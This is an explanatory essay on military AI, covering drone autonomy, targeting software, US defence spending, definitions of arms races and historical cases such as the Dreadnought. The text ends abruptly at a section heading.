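# Arms races in military AI that have no clear endpoint, and how fast innovation hinders their control

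## Military AI and arms control: the basic terms

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that until recently required human perception or judgement, such as finding a tank in a video feed, steering a drone or sorting intelligence reports. Most of it relies on machine learning, in which a program derives the rules for a task from examples instead of having engineers write them out. Several states are competing to put such software into their weapons and headquarters, and diplomats have discussed limiting some of it for years. A conference in Geneva in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this outcome to American and Russian opposition.

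### What armed forces use AI for

The term "military AI" covers many different programmes and machines. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive guide from a group that tracks civilian harm in war, describes many overlapping algorithms, each of which automates a task that people used to do. The guide divides an attack into six stages: collecting sensor data, surveillance, identification, target selection, the strike, and damage assessment. AI can be used at any stage. Armies adopt it largely because phones, satellites and drones now produce more data than human analysts can read at the speed commanders want.

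Target recognition is the most basic use of military AI. According to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law puts a small computer on its drones that runs a neural network, which draws on hours of combat footage to recognise tanks, lighter vehicles and flying objects. A Ukrainian soldier told Martyshchenko, in Radio Svoboda's *«Знайшов – уразив»* (2026), that the AI picks out a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not see and puts a square around it.

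Object recognition software can detect a vehicle without identifying the people inside it. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in 2019, software from the Pentagon's Project Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, identifies the three men inside as farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died and the third lost an arm; the US military rejected his claim. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

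In drone guidance, AI does some of the flying. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by watching its camera feed, and enemy jamming tends to cut that feed just when the drone gets close to its target. The Fourth Law built a drone called the Lupynis-10-TFL-1 to address this problem. At a test that NPR attended in 2026, the pilot chose a moving car on his screen, waited for the signal that the drone had locked on, and let go of the control stick. The onboard computer flies the last 500 metres. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, reports that the Ukrainian and Russian armies both use drones with AI for recognising targets, navigating and homing in.

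Decision support systems are software that combines data from many sources, shows commanders what is happening, and speeds up the choice of targets. The largest documented example is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the system had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. Stanley was praising his own programme, and his figure measures speed, not how many of the targets were the right ones. He also said, in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. Ukraine has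 its own counterpart, Delta, which merges drone video, satellite data, acoustic sensors and soldiers' reports into one shared picture. Zagorodnyuk (2026), a former Ukrainian defence minister, credits that flow of data in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* with cutting the time between spotting a target and hitting it to minutes, sometimes seconds.

Planning is further behind, according to Stanley. He told the same conference in September 2026 that his department was good at tactical uses but not at linking its supply data all the way back to the early suppliers, which it would need to do to prepare for a war of 90, 120 or 180 days. The Pentagon is working on this, so the documented case is an unfinished project.

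Cyber operations are the last of the main uses, and the hardest to observe. *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic on Russian operators who hand whole espionage and weapons workflows to AI agents, which are programs that carry out long sequences of steps on their own. Google and Microsoft also reported during 2026 that state-sponsored hackers had exploited their models. Companies can report only the misuse they detect, so its true extent is unknown.

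### Autonomous weapon systems

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft under discussion in Geneva by the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), similarly defines it as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The group agreed on this phrasing only provisionally. In a working paper (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the later version of the definition workable and urged states not to narrow it.

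An autonomous weapon selects its own targets after a person switches it on and sends it out. A remotely piloted drone does not meet this definition because a person, even from far away, finds the target and steers the weapon to it. Advisory software such as Maven does not meet it either. The software may put a building on a list, but a person decides whether to attack, and a separate weapon carries out the attack.

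According to a United Nations transcript of the expert group's discussions in 2026, a weapon falls under the definition if its users specify only a class of targets and leave the system to determine which objects in that class to attack. Orders to hit any tank in a valley would be an example. Orders to hit a particular formation that the soldiers themselves have identified are different, because people have selected the target.

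National policies use looser language. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designers of autonomous weapons to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the people in charge use force. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) criticises the directive for leaving the meaning of "appropriate" somewhat unclear, especially when jamming cuts the link to the operator.

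A weapon can easily pass from one of these classes to another, as one Ukrainian drone shows. The Kolibri 10 Advance is a mass-produced FPV drone that would be an ordinary remotely piloted weapon without a guidance module. Its makers fit it with the TFL-1, the same module the Lupynis carries. According to the trade site DroneXL (2026), the operator can then designate a target up to 1,000 metres away, including a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour, and the drone completes the strike even if it loses all contact. A person still picks the target, so the Kolibri remains outside the definition. The Fourth Law calls this "Level 1".

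The company plans to move on to drones that search for and destroy targets by themselves. In the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own* (July 2025), the company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, described the present function as the first of five steps. He told NPR that software of this kind can also choose a target, and told WhoWhatWhy that an army can update software "across the battlefield overnight". If the module's processor can run the software for a later step, a technician could install it, and a drone that needed a human to pick out each vehicle in the morning could hunt for vehicles by itself that evening, with the same airframe, camera and explosive charge. Nobody claims that the Kolibri can do this today. Such a change need not be limited to one model, since Ukrainian firms also write stand-alone programs for recognition, navigation and final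 approach that fit many types of drone, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

Fully autonomous weapons may already have been used in combat. Small Wars Journal relays a claim by a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, about a test near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. Once in what he called "Terminator mode", ten drones reportedly cut their radio links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them with no human part in the decision. The evidence is weak, since it is one man's account and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. The government's official position is that it fields no such weapons. McAuliffe and Zagorodnyuk, both writing in 2026, judged that fully autonomous weapons had not yet arrived or were still immature, and Zagorodnyuk noted that most of the intelligence in drone warfare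 was still human. True or not, the story is useful because it describes full autonomy as a setting on a drone that could also fly under human control.

According to Small Wars Journal, military institutions write the rules for a piece of hardware, buy it and then maintain it for its service life. They did not design this routine for AI whose abilities might grow considerably a week after delivery, and armies have little practice with such equipment.

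### A general-purpose technology

A general-purpose technology improves many activities instead of doing one job. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, compare AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and contrast it with discrete inventions such as the submarine. Engineers in private companies and research organisations do most of the work on AI, as one would expect when so many of its uses, and therefore its paying customers, are civilian. Azhnyuk, for example, ran a company before the war that sold a million AI-assisted cameras for watching pets and tossing them treats, and now makes what he described to NPR as "cameras that fling explosives".

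Armed forces therefore depend on an industry they do not direct. The hackers in Anthropic's report used a commercial product. The Pentagon buys Maven from Palantir. It also has trouble getting enough computing power, because it cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres, and it has asked Congress to pay for government-owned ones.

Military AI is hard to limit because AI has many civilian uses. A government can close a landmine factory without disrupting other industries, but a ban on all AI would also affect hospitals and banks. Lamberth and Scharre liken such a ban to a nineteenth-century treaty against industrialisation, and add that people do not agree on what counts as AI. They think a total ban on military AI is unworkable and that attempts to stop the technology from spreading are unlikely to succeed. But they think states could prohibit particular military uses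 if it were clear what was banned and each side could verify the other's compliance.

### Arms control and verification

Lamberth and Scharre define arms control as agreements among states to control the research, development, production, fielding or use of certain weapons, or of particular features and applications of weapons. It need not involve disarmament or even a signed text. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both held back from deploying neutron bombs, though they had no formal agreement to do so. "Restraint agreement" is a convenient term for everything from a treaty with inspectors to a tacit understanding.

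The main forms differ in the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from a Washington think tank, sets them out in roughly this order:

- **Non-proliferation** keeps the underlying technology away from states that do not have it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the standard case.
- **Bans on possession** leave the technology alone and forbid making or stockpiling the weapon, as the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel landmines does.
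- **Numerical limits** let each side keep the weapon up to a ceiling. New START, whose term ran to February 2026, capped American and Russian strategic nuclear forces in this way.
- **Rules on use** apply in war itself. The 1925 Geneva protocol on poison gas prohibited the use of gas, and Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would stop binding them if an opponent broke it.

Confidence-building measures are a fifth, more modest form, because they don't limit weapons. States exchange information or let one another observe their forces, so that neither side mistakes an exercise for an attack or assumes the worst about what it cannot see. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 gave its members the right to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

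An arms limit is of little use to a state that cannot tell whether its rival is complying. Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Some treaties provide for formal inspections, such as those of chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention and nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In other cases, states rely on their own intelligence services, as Washington and Moscow did for the nuclear limits they agreed in the 1970s. The landmine treaty requires no formal inspections, but its members must be open about destroying their stocks. As a general rule, according to CNAS, inspections matter most for weapons that a state can develop in secret.

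All of these arrangements are easier to keep when the rivals could be content to stop at some point and when the weapon changes little after they sign. Military AI puts both conditions in doubt. States may be in an arms race, each building up in response to the other, that has no endpoint, meaning no event or level of armament after which they would have little reason to continue. The technology may also change faster than the agreement meant to limit it.

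## Is the competition in military AI an arms race?

Critics and supporters of military AI both talk about an "AI arms race". Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) collects examples. In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. Michael Griffin, a Pentagon under secretary, said in 2018 that there might be such a race but that the United States was not yet in it. By 2020 Will Roper, who ran acquisition for the US Air Force, was warning of a "digital arms race with China". *Mainframes*, a study of AI rhetoric from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a 2020 article whose title calls the AI race an arms race and a 2019 article whose title denies that it is one. People who disagree about this may accept the same facts but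 mean different things by the term.

### Two definitions

In *Arms Races* (1958), the political scientist Samuel Huntington defined an arms race as a "progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions, resulting from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. Michael Wallace, in a 1979 article whose definition Scharre uses, instead defined it by spending, as abnormal growth in the military outlays of two or more nations at the same time, caused by their rivalry. Each definition contains several separate tests.

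| Test | Huntington | Wallace |
|---|---|---|
| What grows | Arms, in number or quality, in peacetime | Military spending |
| How fast | No threshold | Above about 10 percent a year in real terms, sometimes 20 to 25; the normal rate is 4 to 5 |
| Who races | Two states or two coalitions | Two or more nations with roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent policies |
| Why they arm | Conflicting purposes or mutual fears | Pressure from the rivalry, not domestic forces |

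In Huntington's view, a government that builds warships to help its shipyards or reduce unemployment is not in an arms race, and neither is one that thinks it needs the ships whatever other states do. His example was the US Navy, which grew in the 1880s and 1890s for reasons apparently unrelated to any other power. He also rejected the idea of a "general" arms race among many states. He thought apparent examples were either coincidences or the sum of several two-sided rivalries.

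Two states that keep replacing their weapons with better ones at a steady cost could be racing by Huntington's definition but not by Wallace's. Wallace regarded modernisation as normal behaviour for a state, even when a government aims it at a particular competitor.

Some scholars have given up on the term. *A Misleading Metaphor* (Costlow, Peters and Balzer, 2023) reports that the strategist Colin Gray, who wrote a widely used definition in 1971, later reviewed 25 years of other scholars' research and concluded that nobody could define an arms race usefully. The two definitions above are still worth having because researchers can check most of their parts against evidence.

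### The case against the term in 2021

Scharre argued that there was no AI arms race. His first reason was that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, so a country that adopts it across its economy is in a technology race at most. He expected the largest long-term advantages to come from civilian uses such as raising productivity.

Scharre's second reason was spending. He accepted that some pairs of states, such as the United States and China, arguably had the comparable capabilities and interdependent policies that Wallace required. But Bloomberg Government estimated American military research and development on AI at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, or about 0.7 percent of a defence budget of more than $700 billion. Scharre thought this was far too little for an arms race. Adding private investment would make the total much larger but weaken the case for calling the competition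 an *arms* race, because most of that money does not go into weapons.

Heather Roff had objected to the framing two years earlier in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, writing that it "misrepresents the competition going on among countries", a line Scharre quotes. This kind of objection does not depend on how much states spend. If they are competing over many different things, from chips to logistics software, a single term for all of it will mislead people.

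The spending argument is incomplete because Wallace's test concerns growth, while Scharre's 0.7 percent figure is a share. The figure shows that AI was a minor item in 2020, but not how fast it was growing, since a small programme can double every year and remain small for some time. The figure does show that AI could not then have been driving the defence budget as a whole, which is what Wallace measured.

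The first argument also applies better to a data centre, which is not a weapon, than to a drone that steers itself into a vehicle. Two states that each try to field better drones of this kind than the other are competing in arms, whatever one calls their competition in AI generally.

Scharre kept to his view in a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He said AI made up roughly 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget and described an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the military whose organisation can absorb the technology.

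### American spending in fiscal 2026 and 2027

The Pentagon's requests have grown a great deal since 2021. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025) included $13.4 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems in the year beginning October 2025. For fiscal 2027 the department, by then renamed the Department of War, sought $74.2 billion. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) divides this into $53.6 billion for "drone dominance", which includes defences against drones, and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems.

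Most of the increase would go to one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which took over an earlier programme for buying thousands of cheap drones. Its budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, which *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (Breaking Defense, 2026) calculates as a 24,070 percent increase. *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes this as apparently the largest one-year rise for any defence programme or office. *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations' military budgets* notes that the sum exceeds the entire defence budget of Ukraine, South Korea or Israel.

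Mondaq's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a law firm's breakdown, lists a separate request of $58.5 billion for AI itself and for the network meant to link the commands of all the services. Of that, $46 billion over several years is for what the Pentagon calls a "sovereign AI arsenal", mainly computing infrastructure. Another $6.8 billion would put AI into platforms and systems. DefenseScoop reports close to $30 billion for supercomputers and the facilities to run them.

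Congress has not agreed to these requests. Only $1 billion of the DAWG money was in the regular budget. The rest was in a one-time $350 billion package that Republicans would have to pass on a party-line vote. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) assigns $102.5 billion of that package to "next generation technology and autonomy". In November 2026 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, called it an "open question" whether his party had the votes, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

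*Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its November bill, lists only $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an extra $3 billion for DAWG. That is about a twelfth of what the Pentagon requested, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same programmes. Because it is only a request, the Pentagon's $74 billion does not show what the United States spends on autonomy.

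Money that Congress does approve can also take a long time to reach contractors. The committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous one-time package almost a year after it became law.

### Why the spending is hard to measure

No one can say how fast American spending on autonomy has grown over the past decade, because the Pentagon did not count it separately. A senior defence official said in DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* that fiscal 2026 was the first year autonomy had its own section in the budget. The money is also scattered across the budget, and Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, reports a search of the budget documents for words such as "autonomous" and "remotely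 operated". Such a search would miss a programme that uses AI if its managers describe it in other words.

The category also includes a lot that is not AI. According to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*, $9.4 billion of the 2026 request was for unmanned and remotely operated aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground systems. Vehicles make up about nine-tenths of the category. Much of that money pays for airframes, hulls and engines, and human pilots fly some of the aircraft by radio. But software that lets an existing remotely piloted drone finish an attack alone might cost very little and hardly appear in a budget.

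The answer to Scharre's question therefore depends on what one counts as AI spending. The $58.5 billion for AI and command networks is about 4 percent of the Pentagon's requested $1.45 trillion, nearly six times the share he reported for 2020. The $6.8 billion for putting AI into platforms and systems is about 0.5 percent, slightly less than his figure. Neither amount can be fairly compared with the Bloomberg Government estimate, which covered AI research and development across the department.

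Private investment in AI is far larger than military spending on it, which makes a military build-up even harder to measure. When the Pentagon pays Palantir for Maven, its budget shows the price of the contract, but not what the wider industry spent developing the methods Maven uses. Analysts who leave out this investment will understate how much military capability a country is gaining, but if they include it, they will count chatbots and shopping software as arms.

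Outsiders know still less about the other main competitors. China publishes an annual defence total but no figure for military AI, so people often count drones instead. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects Chinese manufacturers to produce 8 to 15 million drones in 2026, but that estimate is for all the country's manufacturers, not for its army. He puts Ukraine's output at 10,000 to 20,000 a day and cites President Volodymyr Zelensky's expectation of ten million for the year. He gives no number for Russia, saying only that it now mass-produces drones and lags badly in AI. A count of drones is also a poor measure of their software, and people still steer most of the drones in Ukraine.

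### The tests applied to the rivals of 2026

Huntington's definition of an arms race excludes Russia and Ukraine because they are at war. He had good reason to leave out wartime production, since he wanted to explain when an arms build-up leads to war and when it replaces war. The exclusion is still odd, because engineers on the two sides respond to each other's drones and jammers faster than almost any peacetime rivals do. Much of what other armies know about AI in combat comes from watching them. The conflict matters here mainly as a source of weapons and lessons for states still at peace.

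The United States and China are at peace with each other, and at least the United States is trying to field more drones and better software. The Pentagon's spending plan leans towards improving weapons. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who directs resources for the Joint Staff, told Breaking Defense that the DAWG money was for "incremental capability" and that the department was not choosing one design to buy forever. China has shown armed four-legged robots at an exercise, and Ferguson says it leads the world in software for controlling swarms. The United States meets Huntington's test of an increase in number or quality, and China very probably does too.

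It is less certain that the competition is "progressive," to use his word, because an arms race should continue and the American plan might not. Breaking Defense warned that the surge in fiscal 2027 could last only one year, since the elections of November 2026 were likely to make another one-time package harder to pass.

Whether US spending meets Wallace's threshold depends on which years and budget figures are compared. The Pentagon's total rose from $860.1 billion in fiscal 2025 to a requested $961.6 billion in 2026, an increase of nearly 12 percent before inflation. But the 2024 total was $909.6 billion, raised by emergency money for Ukraine and Israel, so growth over the two years was only about 6 percent. For 2027, the White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline Fact Sheet* (2026) requests $1.5 trillion for defence as a whole, which is 42 percent more than in 2026 and would easily pass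 the threshold. The Senate committee's bill, at $1.07 trillion, would be around 12 percent above the Pentagon's 2026 total, although the two figures do not cover quite the same accounts. Inflation of 2 or 3 percent would bring that increase to just under the threshold.

Wallace's test also requires the other side's military spending to grow abnormally fast at the same time. China's announced defence budget rose by roughly 7 percent a year between 2021 and 2025, faster than his normal rate but slower than his racing rate, so the published figures do not meet the test. Many foreign analysts believe actual Chinese spending is higher than the official total. If it is also growing faster, the test might be met without anyone outside China being able to show it.

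Whether the United States and China are comparable powers is less disputed. Scharre granted in 2021 that they were, and Ferguson thinks China's AI industry is now approaching parity with the American one. But the two countries are unequal in particular areas. In December 2025 the Pentagon published a plan to raise its drone production to 300,000 by 2027, a small fraction of what Chinese factories make.

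Motive is the hardest test to settle, because American officials cite both their rivals and reasons that Huntington would have ruled out. The 2026 budget overview cites "China's unprecedented military buildup", and the Senate committee attributes its recommendation to threats from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But the largest section of the one-time package, $113.1 billion, is for the defence industrial base, as part of what the Pentagon calls a revival of American industry, and the 2027 budget overview promises hundreds of thousands of jobs. Rogers wanted a slimmer bill to repair "the hole in the defense budget that Venezuela and Iran have created", which means covering the cost of recent operations.

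Under a strict reading of the motive test, the Cold War probably wouldn't count as an arms race either. Costlow and colleagues review three American studies of the nuclear competition from the 1970s and early 1980s, two of them secret at the time, and report that none found a tight pattern of action and reaction. The responses were slow and selective, and each side's habits and institutions shaped them. Soviet officials said in later interviews that the main cause of their build-up was a commission trying to keep weapons development and production stable. If mixed motives are enough to rule out an arms race, then Huntington was wrong to put the United States and the Soviet Union on his list, and hardly anyone would accept that.

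A more sensible question is whether the rivalry is one substantial cause among several. American officials say it is for the United States. The evidence for China is much thinner, because a Chinese programme that resembles an American one may be a response to it or may reflect the same technology becoming available. In autonomous and AI-guided weapons, the two countries therefore probably meet Huntington's definition of an arms race, but do not yet meet Wallace's. China's motives are the least certain part of the judgement under Huntington's definition.

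### Whether the label does harm

The term "arms race" matters because it can affect what governments do. Huntington's definition counts mutual fear as a possible cause, so a government could start a real race by wrongly believing that it was already in one. Scharre worried that leaders who thought they were behind would skip testing in order to field AI first, so he asked states to stop making claims about an AI arms race.

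His best example is the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. During its development, schedule pressure led the programme to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 American service members. However, the programme manager blamed a funding deadline rather than a foreign competitor. The case is good evidence that a military in a hurry will cut tests, but weaker evidence that talk of a race causes the hurry.

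In *Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Haydn Belfield and a co-author are concerned about what the political scientist Charles Glaser calls suboptimal arming, in which a state builds up arms that do not suit the threats it faces. They cite cases from nuclear history in which fear of a rival's progress was overblown. Peter Quaranto, writing for the Kroc Institute at Notre Dame in 2026, accepts that the United States and China are racing but objects to treating the race as something to win. He cites the US strategy of January 2026, which aims for military AI "dominance", and expects that approach to be expensive and to make future conflicts or disasters more likely.

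People can also race when they would do better to slow down. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, concedes that AI developers say they are racing and act accordingly, but argues that this does not settle whether going fast is good for them, even from a selfish point of view. She is writing about AI as a whole, but rushing would also hurt a military commander whose untested system attacks the wrong target.

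Other writers fear that the label "arms race", or the wish to avoid one, will make governments too timid. Costlow and colleagues argue that members of Congress who believe every American weapon sets off an endless cycle of reactions may be afraid to make changes that deterrence requires. They quote Harold Brown, the defence secretary in the late 1970s: "When we build, they build. When we cut, they build." They also note that China began its recent nuclear expansion after the American stockpile had shrunk by more than 80 percent. Like Scharre, they dislike the phrase, but for nearly the opposite reason.

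Ferguson freely calls the competition an arms race and thinks the real danger is neglect. In his account, the United States went to war with Iran in 2026 with costly crewed weapons and few drones, and lost a war it should have won. He argues that it could have destroyed most of Iran's military assets with tens of thousands of AI-enabled drones a day. No country has yet assembled such a force, and he doesn't show that drones alone would have changed the outcome. But the production gap he describes is real, and a government would be making a mistake if it dismissed the gap as arms race rhetoric.

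Scharre would not disagree with that last point. He wanted the United States to test its military AI systems properly, say openly that rushed ones are dangerous, and encourage its rivals to test theirs, but he never proposed that it stop competing. A government can do all of this while taking China's progress seriously. It will still have trouble judging how much progress China has made, and it could wrongly believe for years that China is ahead, or that China is not trying, before anyone had the figures to correct the mistake.

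## What would end an arms race

A government that cannot measure its rival's progress will also have trouble knowing when it has armed enough to stop. Huntington named three ways that past arms races ended: war, an agreement to stop, or victory for one state after its rival gave up. An AI arms race could also end if one side got a weapon that settled the contest, or if both sides had so many weapons that more would do them little good.

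### Five endings

Of the ways an arms race could end, a terminal event is the hardest to find in history. In a terminal event, one side gets a weapon that gives it a decisive advantage, a lead so large and lasting that its rivals can no longer contest it. The closest case is the atomic bomb, which only the United States had from 1945 to 1949. Huntington thought this lead exceptional, because the Americans had built the bomb for one war and carried it over into a new rivalry. A small group of Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build its own bomb. The United States did not attack, and its lead fell from four years with the atomic bomb to ten months with the hydrogen bomb.

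A government can also believe that an arms race has an endpoint when it has none. Germany's rulers thought their Army Law of 1893 had given them an army that no other power could surpass, so they stopped enlarging it and spent the money on a navy. In 1911 they realised that France and Russia together were stronger on land, and they had to enlarge the army quickly.

Saturation is the level beyond which more or better arms add little to a state's security. The political scientist James Fearon describes the standard case in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so it needs only enough weapons to be sure that some would survive an attack and be available for retaliation. North Korea has 7 percent of the United States' population and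 a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they do not make invading North Korea any safer.

Some arms races end because one side gives up. Germany began building a battle fleet against Britain in 1898, and Britain outbuilt it. After 1912 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who had led the German programme, accepted a ratio of 16 British capital ships to 10 German ones, although the two governments never reached a formal agreement. Relations between them improved, but Germany then returned to its land race with France, which ended in war in 1914.

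Argentina and Chile ended their race by agreement. Both had been enlarging their forces since 1892 while they quarrelled over their border, and both were running out of money. In 1899 they agreed to restrict further spending, but the border dispute flared up again two years later and they resumed arming. In August 1901 Chile's president told the American minister that his country could not bear the burden and must either use its weapons or reduce them. In 1902 the two governments signed pacts that limited their navies and sent the remaining border questions to arbitration. Huntington thought rising costs lead to a settlement only if they hurt both sides about equally, because a state that can afford to continue will refuse to stop.

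War is the fifth ending. Huntington thought it most likely early in a race, when one state has begun to arm and the other must decide how to respond. The challenged state may attack while it is still ahead, or it may do nothing at first and then rearm in a panic, which gives the challenger a reason to fight before it loses its new advantage.

### Huntington's thirteen races

Huntington listed thirteen arms races between 1840 and his own time. The rivals and dates below are his, but the endings are judgements by editors at the Federation of American Scientists, who reprinted his essay in 1987 and drew on work by Charles Fairbanks and other scholars.

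| Rivals | Arms | Years | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and Britain | Naval | 1840–1866 | Petered out |
| France and Germany | Land | 1874–1894 | Petered out |
| Britain against France and Russia | Naval | 1884–1904 | Petered out |
| Argentina and Chile | Naval | 1890–1902 | Agreement |
| Britain and Germany | Naval | 1898–1912 | Petered out |
| France and Germany | Land | 1911–1914 | War |
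| Britain and the United States | Naval | 1916–1930 | Agreement |
| Japan and the United States | Naval | 1916–1922 | Agreement |
| France and Germany | Land | 1934–1939 | War |
| Soviet Union and Germany | Land | 1934–1941 | War |
| Germany and Britain | Air | 1934–1939 | War |
| United States and Japan | Naval | 1934–1941 | War |
| Soviet Union and United States | Nuclear | 1946– | Unfinished in 1987 |

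The editors also found that races ending in war lasted about 5 years on average, those ending in agreement about 10, and those that petered out 20. (They wrote that five races petered out, but their table has four.) They saw the averages as some support for Huntington's view that war becomes less likely the longer a race goes on.

The support is thin, because four of the five races in the table that led to war began in 1934 and ended in the Second World War. The average therefore mostly reflects how long that one war took to break out. The nuclear race was already the longest on the list in 1987, at 40 years, and it continued until the Soviet Union neared its collapse in 1991.

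Huntington called his own generalisations difficult and dangerous, but he still thought that a race that got past its early years was much more likely to end peacefully than in war. His other main conclusion was that races in numbers are more likely than races in quality to reach a definite end, whether war, agreement or victory.

### Quantity and quality

In a quantitative race, states compete to have more of an existing kind of weapon. According to Huntington, the state with more money and determination gradually pulls ahead, and a rival that has fallen well behind will hardly ever catch up. The race also gets harder to bear, because each round takes more money and people out of civilian life and governments stir up hostility to keep the public willing to pay. Eventually people in one country or the other demand an end to the race, by negotiation or by war.

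In a qualitative race, states replace existing weapons with better ones. Each new weapon makes the old stock less valuable, so the state with the largest stock loses the most and the two sides start again closer to equal. Huntington compared a quantitative race to a marathon of unknown length and a qualitative one to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a new starting line. The faster the innovation, the less time either side has to build up a lead in any one weapon, so arms races keep restarting and never end.

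He expected few breakthroughs to give a lasting lead. Scientists working separately on the same problem tend to find the same answer at about the same time. A new weapon also takes years to get from design to large-scale use, during which the rival will hear of it and start its own programme.

Huntington also argued that a qualitative race is cheaper, because governments can pay for new weapons by giving up old ones. British naval spending fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, while the navy was introducing a new type of battleship. But his figures conveniently end before Britain authorised four extra battleships in 1909, when it wrongly suspected Germany of building more than it had announced. He conceded that costs rise a lot when a state keeps both the old weapons and the new. This may apply to the United States, which still relies on crewed ships and aircraft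 and would be paying for drones as well if Congress granted the Pentagon's request.

### The Dreadnought

The Dreadnought, a new battleship, is Huntington's best example of how an innovation resets a race. In 1904, Sir John Fisher proposed that Britain build a battleship whose main armament was all big guns. Such a ship would make every existing battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. The British navy had traditionally avoided introducing such inventions, and instead waited for another country to do so and then built quickly to restore its lead.

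Britain had 63 of the older battleships and Germany had 26, a ratio of about 2.4 to 1. By 1908 Britain had authorised 12 Dreadnoughts and Germany 9, or 1.3 to 1. Britain's relative superiority had fallen by some 45 percent in the type of ship that now counted most. Many Germans therefore welcomed Fisher's decision, since they could now hope for parity rather than a fleet just big enough to make a British attack risky.

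Huntington thought Fisher was still right to build the Dreadnought, because some country was going to build such a ship anyway. The United States authorised two similar vessels in March 1905, and Germany was moving towards building its own. By going first, Britain kept a lead throughout. Germany came closest in 1911, when its Dreadnought force was 64 percent as strong as Britain's, and soon afterwards Tirpitz accepted a ratio of 16 to 10 in Britain's favour.

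This outcome counts against the claim that qualitative races tend toward equality. The Dreadnought narrowed the gap between the two navies for a few years, but the country that could build more ships still won. France had the same experience earlier. It drew level with Britain in fast steam battleships in 1858 and matched or led Britain in ironclads from 1860 to 1865. By 1866, however, Britain had 19 ironclads to France's 13, which returned the two navies to roughly their original 3:2 ratio.

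Huntington argued that Britain kept its lead because innovation had reset its naval race with Germany only once. If Germany had brought out a "super-Dreadnought" in 1909, he wrote, Britain would have had to begin again. Innovation therefore tends to make rivals equal only if the next one comes before the richer state has had time to outbuild its rival in the last one. Battleships took years to build and stayed in service for much longer, which gave Britain enough time.

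### A test on American and Soviet forces

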